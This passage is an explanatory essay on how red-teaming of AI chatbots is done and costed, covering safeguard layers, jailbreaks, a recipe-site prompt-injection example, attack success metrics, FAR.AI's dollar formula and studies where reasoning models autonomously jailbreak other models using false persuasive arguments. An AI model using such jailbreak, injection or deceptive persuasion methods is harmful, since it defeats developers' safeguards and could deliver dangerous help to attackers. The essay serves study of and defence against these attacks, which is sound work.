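# The economics of red-teaming AI systems and how to budget safety testing

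## What red-teaming is and what it is used against

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before hostile users do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" stand in for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Red teams attack an AI model mostly by writing to it. They try to get help that the developer has decided the model should refuse, such as help with a weapon or a break-in, and report what worked.

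Red-teaming requires paying for experts and computing, and hostile users have costs of their own. The economics of red-teaming is the study of how these costs compare and how much testing is worth buying. Both costs depend on the safeguards an attacker must get past to obtain a harmful answer.

### The layers of a deployed system

Developers usually surround a chatbot's model with safeguards, a term that covers everything meant to stop harmful use.

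Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of requests to decline, or has people rate its answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. Whether such training holds up under attack remains an open question, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body.

Filters sit outside the model. They are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the request or the reply and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. This "safety margin" catches more disguised attacks but also turns away some honest users. Such refusals can be rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter system that refuses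 0.05% of real traffic and uses a fortieth of the computation of the baseline design.

Account monitoring works more slowly, because staff and software look for patterns of misuse after the fact and then close accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), though that figure covers every kind of violation, not only attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as risky, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. An attacker who is banned loses the account and whatever it took to open it, whereas one who is refused only has to try again.

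The same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. Safeguards also change after release. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5, and in response Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. A red-team result therefore applies to one configuration at one date, and buyers should expect to pay for testing again.

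### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes a model give help its safeguards should have refused. For example, a cooking website's assistant might be instructed never to give out dessert recipes. If it refuses a request for chocolate cake but provides the recipe when a visitor asks for a breakfast loaf with cocoa, sugar and icing, the visitor has jailbroken it.

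That trick yields only one cake. A paragraph that unlocked every dessert in the book when pasted in front of any request would be a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain and can therefore be reused. Developers worry about these most. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the company's aim as making ordinary jailbreaks narrow and universal ones very expensive to produce. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of that month, but it expects that people will eventually find some.

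The claim "no universal jailbreak found" depends heavily on how "universal" is defined. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An attack that drew such answers to seven of the eight would count as universal under FAR.AI's definition but not under the paper's.

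In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the AI reads. For example, if the cooking assistant can read web pages, someone could hide a line in a recipe page telling any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of flour. A visitor who asks for a summary of the page then gets an advertisement. The attacker doesn't need an account on the cooking site, so banning accounts does nothing to stop them.

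### How a test runs

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into four steps: assemble a team and set objectives, write attacks and enter them, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. The second and third steps follow a fairly standard procedure. The testers list harmful requests, apply an attack to each one, and send the result to the target model, the one under test. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, decides whether each reply counts as a success. The testers then report an attack success rate.

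Attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and those 30 fall on 12 different requests, the rate is 3% by attempts and 12% by requests. A reader who sees only one of these figures can easily mistake it for the other.

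The effort behind each attempt also matters. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the testing company Gray Swan, put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5 gave the attacker 400 turns and let it rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reported that this attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, against 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The results for Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Neon are barely comparable, despite the similar percentages, because the effort behind each attempt was so different.

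Measured attack success also depends on the judge that decides which attacks worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges from earlier papers on identical model outputs. On one set of 520 replies from Llama 3, a small model from Meta, the strictest judge counted about 10 successes (1.9%) and the most generous about 40 (7.7%). A human labeller counted 26. Of the replies the generous judge counted as successes, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It was given only the reply and based its verdict on the topic. The strict judge missed 14 replies that supplied fake news, fake reviews and similar content. The two judges also gave opposite results on whether Llama 3 was easier or harder to attack than its predecessor, while the human labels showed little difference.

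The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point more than the truth. Still, a fourfold spread on the same text is large, and it means that the cost of a test divided by its number of successes also varies fourfold depending on the judge. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

### Tokens and prices

Most cost figures for automated attacks depend on the number of tokens used. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. When a program uses a model, the developer charges for both input and output tokens. At its launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

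A single question of 200 tokens with a 400-token answer then costs 2.2 cents. Conversations cost more than the sum of their questions, because the model keeps no memory between turns and the user's program has to send the whole exchange again each time. Over ten turns of that size the input adds up to 29,000 tokens and the output to 4,000. This makes 29 cents plus 20 cents, or 49 cents, where ten unconnected questions would have cost 22. A thousand such conversations come to $490. (Developers often discount repeated input, which lowers the figure. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, raise it, since those steps usually count as output.)

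The cost of an automated test includes other models besides the target. If a judge model at the same price reads each finished conversation of 6,000 tokens, it adds about 6 cents, and using a model to write the attacks costs extra.

### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and audits

Red-teaming has several neighbours that people confuse with it, and they answer different questions.

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, so its scores are comparable. Prompts prepared in advance like this are called static attacks. A good red team uses adaptive attacks, changing its prompts in response to what the target does. This lets it follow up a weakness as soon as it sees one, but Ofcom notes that it also makes the results of different exercises hard to compare. The two methods can overlap. Gray Swan, for example, uses attacks from public red-teaming competitions in its benchmarks.

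A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported both capability and safeguard results for its Astra model. Astra scored 100% on a test of building working exploits from known software flaws. It also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. The exploit score indicates what an attacker could gain, and the refusal rate indicates how often an attempt fails. Setting a testing budget requires both measures, because even weak safeguards aren't worth much testing on a model that can do little harm.

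An audit checks an organisation against a standard and ends in a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one will share less about possible weaknesses. A team that expects a grade has reason to steer the testers away from its worst code, which is where they should be looking.

Feffer and colleagues are sceptical of how companies and governments use the term. They examined six exercises, most of them run by companies, and found no agreement on scope, method or threat model (the description of which attackers a system must resist, including their skill, money, time, access and aims). Only three of the six had published specific examples of the harmful output they found. They conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". This seems a fair criticism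 of the loose public definitions of the time, and it is a reason to ask what kind of attacker any red-team result assumes and what resources that attacker had.

### Early experiments

The two studies that shaped the practice are from 2022 and are now outdated. They tested attacks on research chatbots that were far weaker than current models and had little of the protection described above. But they introduced the two basic ways to staff a red team, and both measured the results.

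In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" in missing this one. Researchers responded by paying people to look for such oversights in advance.

Anthropic ran the largest early effort of this kind. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers, nearly all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, tried to make a chatbot behave badly. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. They produced 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them as successful. At those pay rates, the whole set would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, or $4.30 to $5.40 per self-declared success, excluding staff time. The main scientific finding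 was that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

The study also showed the limits of crowdsourced attacks. Around 50 people supplied about 80% of them. Some workers filled in the same template repeatedly because they were paid per task, not per discovery. When other reviewers scored a sample of the conversations, their agreement on what counted as a success was poor to fair (0.55 for yes-or-no judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody had tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's own staff knew of successful types of attack that no crowdworker had found. Ganguli and colleagues called manual red-teaming expensive, and possibly slow, to do at scale.

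Earlier the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had tested the alternative of using one language model to attack another, and it remains the best-known early case. An attacker model at DeepMind wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether the answers were offensive. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the attacker to seek out offensive answers, and the most aggressive version got them more than 40% of the time. But 78% of that version's questions contained the same word, because it had found one weakness and kept exploiting it.

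Attacker models have moved from asking single questions to using persuasion across whole conversations, and companies now also buy attacks from outsiders through contests and bounties. The problem with the 40% result remains. One reliable weakness is enough for someone who wants to do harm, but a tester learns nothing from the ten-thousandth copy of it.

### One flaw or all of them

Attackers and testers pay to search for the same flaws, often with the same tools, but an attacker can stop at the first one, while a tester wants to find them all. Suppose a system has 20 equally hard-to-find flaws, and an hour of searching has about a 1% chance of finding any particular one. An attacker would need 5 hours on average to find one flaw, while a tester would need about 360 hours on average to find all 20.

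Most of the protection from testing comes at the end of the search, when each further flaw takes longest to find. After about 67 hours, the tester has found and fixed 10 of the 20 flaws, which raises the attacker's average time to find one from 5 hours to 10. Finding and fixing 19 takes the tester about 260 hours and raises the attacker's average to 100.

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, which helps the tester if both sides tend to find the easy ones first. A developer can also switch off the outer layers of defence to test each layer alone, and fixing a flaw once closes it to every attacker. Anthropic says its goal for Fable 5 is to be the first, with its partners, to find and fix major jailbreaks. Whether a given amount of testing achieves that depends on how long attackers will keep searching, which in turn depends on what an hour of searching costs them.

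## How the cost of an attack is measured

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate on its own does not show how much effort each success took. In a case like the one the paper uses, testers send the same harmful request to two models. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If the test allows ten tries and the pattern holds for every request, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

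Older branches of computer security measure the effort of an attack by its work factor, the amount of computing an adversary must do to break a system. Someone with unlimited time can break almost any cipher by trying every key, so cryptographers estimate how long that would take. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models the same way. On this view, a defender can accept an imperfect model if breaking it takes more effort than a realistic attacker would put in.

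An attack on a chatbot uses messages to the target, computing power, an expert's time, and money. Researchers have based measures on each of these, and the choice of unit can change which attack looks strongest or which model looks safest.

### Messages to the target

Messages are the easiest thing to count. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts "target calls", where each reply the target model generates is one call. It gives every attack the same budget of calls for each harmful request and stops the attack as soon as it succeeds. The success rate at a budget of 20 is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within 20 calls.

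When 11 published attacks were rerun this way, their ranking changed with the budget. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, an attack called TAP, in which an attacker model keeps revising the request, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the same request, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Which of the two suits an attacker better therefore depends on how many calls they expect to make before being banned.

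Target calls are a practical unit for measuring attacks on commercial systems. Every attack through a public interface has to send messages to the target, and outsiders can count them without knowing how the model works. Messages are also scarce, because providers limit how fast a customer can send them and may close accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. An attacker with $10,000 but only one account that survives 50 suspicious messages is in effect limited to 50 messages.

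But counting target calls leaves out the work done on the attacker's side. ReNeLLM, the automated attack that made the fewest target calls, needed only 3.9 per request and succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests across five targets. It did this by having an attacker model rewrite each request, often several times, before sending it to the target. For this reason, He and colleagues report attacker calls separately. They found no attack using an attacker model in which both counts were low.

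Calls also differ in price. In the ten-turn conversation with Claude Fable 5 priced earlier, the first turn costs 2.2 cents and the tenth 7.6 cents.

### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations instead, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Running a model takes roughly

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A 250-token reply from a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 trillion operations, or 4 teraFLOPs. The researchers apply this to the target, the attacker model and the judge to get a total for each step of an attack. Attacks that work on the target's internals also pay for the calculations they run there.

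Each attack could run for up to ten steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted the share of requests broken so far against the average computation spent so far, and called this plot a risk-compute curve. From it they read off the computation at which the attacks had broken half of the requests.

This measure shows differences that success rates miss. PAIR, another attack in which an attacker model rewrites the request after each failure, succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and on 97% against a version with 14 times as many parameters. But succeeding on half of the requests took 15.5 teraFLOPs for the small model and 38.9 for the large one. An attack on the large model's internals took 399.7 teraFLOPs to reach the same point, about ten times as much as PAIR, and had a lower final success rate (73%). An attacker with limited compute would have no reason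 to use it on that model.

Part of the gap between the two Qwen models comes from their size, not their safety. By the formula above, every token from the larger model takes 14 times as much computation, whether the model complies or refuses. A big model can therefore look robust in this unit just because it takes more computation to run. The unit is also hard to apply to commercial systems, because outsiders don't know how much computation a closed model uses and pay the developer's price per token. He and colleagues add that attacks using the same amount of computation can involve very different amounts of contact with the target. An attacker can run a model at home for a week without risking a ban.

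Ehghaghi and colleagues record an attack's cost as infinite if it fails to break half of the requests within ten steps, which can make a model look safer than it is. Against one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the PAIR attack had broken 42% of requests when the test stopped, and it might well have reached half with a few more steps.

### Average spending per success

Testers can also divide whatever an attack used by what it achieved. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define the cost per successful jailbreak as

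cost per success = average spending per request ÷ success rate.

If an attacker spends an average of 6 turns per request and succeeds on 20% of requests, each success takes 30 turns on average. This figure includes the turns spent on failed requests, as it should, because they are also part of the attacker's effort.

Miah and colleagues use cost per success to test a defence that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it answers. They divide the attacker's cost per success with the defence by the cost without it. Across seven attacks, this ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122.

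When successes are rare, one more or one fewer can change such a ratio a lot. The multiplier of 122 comes from an attack called ICON, whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%. That fall accounts for a factor of 51, and the rest comes from the attacker using about 2.4 times as much effort per request. But the test had only 120 requests, so 1.7% is two successes. One more success would have cut the multiplier to about 81, and one fewer would have doubled it.

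Miah and colleagues also measured effort in different units for different attacks, counting turns for some and whole attempts, search iterations or reformulations for others. Each multiplier makes sense by itself, but the underlying costs aren't comparable.

An average can also fail to match any real attacker's costs. Suppose half of the requests succeed on the first try and the other half still fail at the limit of ten tries. The average is then 5.5 tries per request, which at a 50% success rate comes to 11 tries per success. But an attacker who wants one of the easy answers needs only 1 try, and one who wants a hard answer makes 10 tries and gets nothing.

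### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures attacks by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to reliably answer requests about biological misuse. A similar result on the later model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

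The expert who broke the earlier model found and applied an already public attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time it took to invent. Against the later model, the team had to develop a new attack. The 40-fold rise therefore partly reflects the difference between finding an existing attack and inventing a new one. Other attackers would face the same difference, but only until someone published the new attack.

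In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies attributes these differences to how much developers had invested in safeguards, particularly in the domains that worried them most. General ability seems to matter much less. In AISI's comparison, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

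Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, who had been attacking models for two years and already had methods that the measured hours don't reflect. Hours also leave out the cost of computing. But they do measure skilled labor, which is probably the scarcest resource for many attackers and which counts of messages or operations don't capture.

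Converting hours to money leaves out some of the difficulty of an attack. At an assumed $200 an hour, 10 minutes of work costs $33 and 7 hours costs $1,400. Neither sum would stop a determined group, but it would still have to find someone able and willing to do the work.

### FAR.AI's dollar formula

The most detailed attempt to put a price on jailbreaks comes from FAR.AI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, imagine an attacker who works through a long list of candidate attacks in random order, looking for one universal jailbreak. The attacker first screens each candidate on 8 harmful requests. If it works on at least 4, the attacker tests it on about 100, and stops at the first candidate that passes this longer test. The expected cost is

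cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor.

The price per attempt is the number of tokens used, multiplied by what the developer charges for them. In this illustration it is $0.02.

The average number of attempts per candidate depends on how many candidates pass the screen. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and those that pass get another 95, for a total of 103. That total is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one. If 5% of candidates pass, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. The screen rejects few good attacks, since one that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing. An attack that works 25% of the time has an 11% chance.

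The number of candidates per success is the number on the list divided by the number expected to pass both tests. If 10 out of 1,000 are expected to pass, the attacker works through an average of 100 for each success.

Multiplying these three factors gives $0.02 × 12.75 × 100 = $25.50. A redundancy factor of 1.5 raises this to about $38. Without the screen, every candidate would get all 103 attempts, and the same search would cost about $309.

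The redundancy factor accounts for the possibility that ten successful attacks may be ten versions of one idea. FAR.AI breaks each attack into building blocks and measures the overlap between two attacks as the share of their blocks they have in common. For n equally good attacks with an average overlap of r, the factor is 1 + (n − 1) × r. With ten attacks, it ranges from 1 if they have nothing in common to 10 if they are identical. An average overlap of about 6% between ten attacks gives the 1.5 used here.

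The factor for how much successful attacks resemble one another is probably the most debatable part of the formula. An attacker who draws candidates at random will find the first success just as quickly whether or not the successes are alike, because only their number matters. Resemblance matters later, when the developer fixes one weakness and all the attacks that relied on it stop working. The factor therefore makes more sense as a measure of how easily a developer could cut off the supply of jailbreaks than as part of the cost of finding the first one.

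### The July 2026 results

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from public papers, code repositories and forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tried 1,500 of these on four leading models: 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each. An attack counted as universal if it met FAR.AI's 75% standard in at least one domain. To save money, FAR.AI ran all 1,500 attacks on 8 requests per domain and used the full set only for those that passed two rounds of screening.

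Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing FAR.AI's spending by the number found gives an average cost per jailbreak of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies total spending of only about $3,700 and $5,000. Neither random search nor the expert attacks produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

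These averages are close to what a tester pays per flaw. For an attacker, who can stop at the first one, FAR.AI used its formula to estimate the cost of a single universal jailbreak in each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Biological | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
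| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |

The two ways of counting can give very different prices. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives an average of $24, while the formula puts the first jailbreak at $206. An attack that is universal in at least one domain costs $58 on average. The post overstates this technical result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information in every domain, because no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

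Attacks were much more likely to be universal when an expert red-teamer guided them. The universal share rose from 6.3% in the random search to 77% with the expert for Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's pool was half the size of the random one but included 385 universal jailbreaks of Grok and 231 of Gemini. The expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently, because expert attacks also did well in most of the domains where random attacks did. FAR.AI's headline prices cover only the random search. A price for the expert's version would have to include the expert's time, and perhaps something for the years spent learning what works.

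Newer models aren't always harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 than of its predecessor, Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 did better in biology.

The July tests predate models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan reports single-attempt success rates on chemical weapons of 1.4% and 5.7% for these two models, which would mean about 71 and 18 attempts per success if attempts were independent. These figures can't be soundly converted into FAR.AI's dollar costs, because the price of an attempt is missing and a single harmful answer is worth much less to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

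### When a search finds nothing

The ">$14.2k" entries in the table come from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n.

The rule comes from finding the highest success rate at which n failures in a row would still be plausible. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 random attacks with no success, the share of attacks that work is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would probably have to try at least 333 on average to find one. FAR.AI applies the same idea by entering about 3 in its formula in place of the zero successes it expected, which gives $14,200.

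This bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change in the models. The bound is also the same for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, and for attackers who skip the screening step. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break in biology than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

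The formula gives an average, although Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much if a jailbreak exists. A random search can end early. If 0.3% of attacks work, about one attacker in ten will find one within 35 tries, at roughly a tenth of the average cost or less. Someone defending against a thousand independent attackers should worry more about the hundred or so who succeed this early, spending up to about $1,500 each, than about the average.

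### How far to trust the dollar figures

FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its toolkit, including the building blocks, the list of harmful requests and the automated judge. Timm and colleagues accept that for attackers who would first have to build or obtain these, the cost figures give only a relative comparison between models.

The paper also tests how much its estimates depend on its own choices, and screening matters most. Without screening, the median estimate across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting tested, so the order is more trustworthy than the dollar estimates.

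In one of these tests, raising the success rate that an attack needs to count as universal lowered the estimated cost, although a stricter standard should make a jailbreak harder to find. This is partly because confirming an attack takes fewer attempts when the standard is higher. The estimate therefore includes a good deal of spending on statistical confirmation, which an attacker who wants a single answer quickly wouldn't need.

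Errors by the automated judge probably push the cost estimates up. FAR.AI had its own red-teamers label 600 replies and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the 75% standard.

In biology the judge missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly across answers, even a perfect attack would score only about 67% on average. They can't be, because ten of the expert attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the standard in biology. The judge presumably misses weaker answers more often than detailed ones. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than a similar result would be in cyber, where the judge missed only 11.4% of successes.

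A larger gap is that FAR.AI tested only static attacks. Its researchers left out adaptive ones because running them across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. An attacker who targets only one model in one domain may be able to afford an adaptive search.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.8 in an earlier round of the same tests, yet Anthropic's 400-turn automated attacker succeeded against it more than half the time. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests counted different kinds of success. But a buyer who saw only FAR.AI's result could easily overestimate how well the model resists a patient attacker.

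AISI's results also suggest that random search with prepared attacks isn't always the cheapest way to break a model. Its team broke a well-defended model with a new attack in a little over 7 hours. That labour would cost $1,400 at the rate assumed earlier, about a tenth of FAR.AI's bound. The comparison is rough because the model was older and the experts were unusually skilled.

FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Its judge looked for specific, relevant and usable detail, so a confident set of wrong instructions could pass. Timm and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, but also newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve. AISI similarly reports that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards. The answers FAR.AI obtained were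 therefore probably accurate enough to matter, at least those from the stronger models.

Even a perfectly accurate price wouldn't show what the attacker gets for the money. A $200 jailbreak that yields textbook chemistry is less worrying than a $5,000 one that helps with each step of making a weapon. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the severity scores that security teams give to software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks on how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Attack cost relates mainly to ease of use, and a developer needs all three grades to decide which flaw to fix first.

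## What happens when an AI model does the persuading

FAR.AI priced attacks that people had assembled in advance. An AI model can also attack through conversation, answering each refusal with a new argument. If this works without supervision, an attacker pays mostly for tokens and needs fewer of the expert hours that AISI counts.

A persuasion-based attack uses ordinary language to give the target model reasons to comply, which are usually false. For example, a visitor to the cooking website might claim to be its pastry chef and ask for the cake recipe to check it for errors.

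Other attacks contain no argument. Some add a string of meaningless characters that a computer search has found to make compliance more likely, and others put the request in code so that the safeguards don't recognise it. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that filters can easily catch meaningless strings, which look nothing like normal writing. A persuasive message passes these filters because it looks like normal writing.

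Disguising a harmful request now rarely works on its own against the best-defended models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that encoded and templated requests succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. A single persuasive message succeeded more than ten times as often, in 3.00% and 0.42% of attempts respectively. The persuasive messages followed a 2024 method in which Zeng and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using persuasion techniques that work on people.

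### Four attackers and nine targets

In an experiment published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, Hagendorff and colleagues used four off-the-shelf reasoning models as attackers, without special training. They gave each one written instructions to jailbreak another model, then left it to hold the conversation alone. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The nine targets included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are now more than a year old.

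The test used 70 harmful requests in seven areas, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. The original wording of each request appeared only in the attacker's instructions, and the attacker decided how to lead up to the request over ten turns. Each of the 4 attackers faced each of the 9 targets on all 70 requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages to the targets.

Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges' (0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement).

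The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, meaning 68 of the 70 requests reached the top score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. The study tried each request in 36 conversations, for a total of 360 replies per request. A typical conversation succeeded much less often, and the share of individual replies with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

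The results for single models varied widely:

| Role | Model | Requests that reached the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 61 (87.14%) |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71.43%) |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 9 (12.86%) |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 (90%) |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71.43%) |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | 50 (71.43%) |
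| Target | GPT-4o | 43 (61.43%) |
| Target | o4-mini | 24 (34.29%) |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 23 (32.86%) |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 (2.86%) |

These are also best-case figures for the attacker, because a request counts as a success if it worked against any of the nine targets. One weak target can therefore supply most of an attacker's score. DeepSeek-V3 alone gave top-scoring answers to 63 requests. Claude 4 Sonnet mostly resisted all four attackers and refused about half of their messages, while DeepSeek-V3 refused 4%. But the two successes against Claude are too few for a precise rate, and Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's 2025 preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8%.

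Qwen3 235B failed as an attacker largely because of its own mistakes. It often revealed its tactics in its messages, despite instructions not to. It also sometimes confused its role with the target's and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

### What the result depended on

In the first of four further tests that help explain these results, the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, with only 3 of 70, so the conversations clearly made a difference. Some of that difference may come from the number of attempts, since a direct request had one reply to succeed and the four attackers had 40.

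The second test replaced the reasoning model with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, and kept the instructions the same. Only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential, but one model is weak evidence for that. Qwen3 235B does reason, but the replies it drew had a lower average harm score (0.55) than those DeepSeek-V3 drew (0.885).

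In a third test, the attacker model received only a brief order to jailbreak the target and did not appear able to do so. The full instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive pretesting, explained how to handle refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. The attacker models mostly followed these suggestions, so although they ran the conversations on their own, people had done part of the persuading beforehand. Someone mounting such an attack would pay for that preparation once and could spread the cost over many uses.

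The last test added a reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if any earlier message had sought something harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 tried to get the target to comply with ten requests, 5 of 900 replies reached the top score. The reminder adds only a few sentences to each message, so it looks like a very cheap defence. But the five successes could have come from five of the ten requests, and the researchers did not establish how many honest users the reminder would turn away.

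### A rough price for the experiment

Hagendorff and colleagues call the method inexpensive, but their article gives no price. The estimate below uses their message counts, and its other inputs are assumptions.

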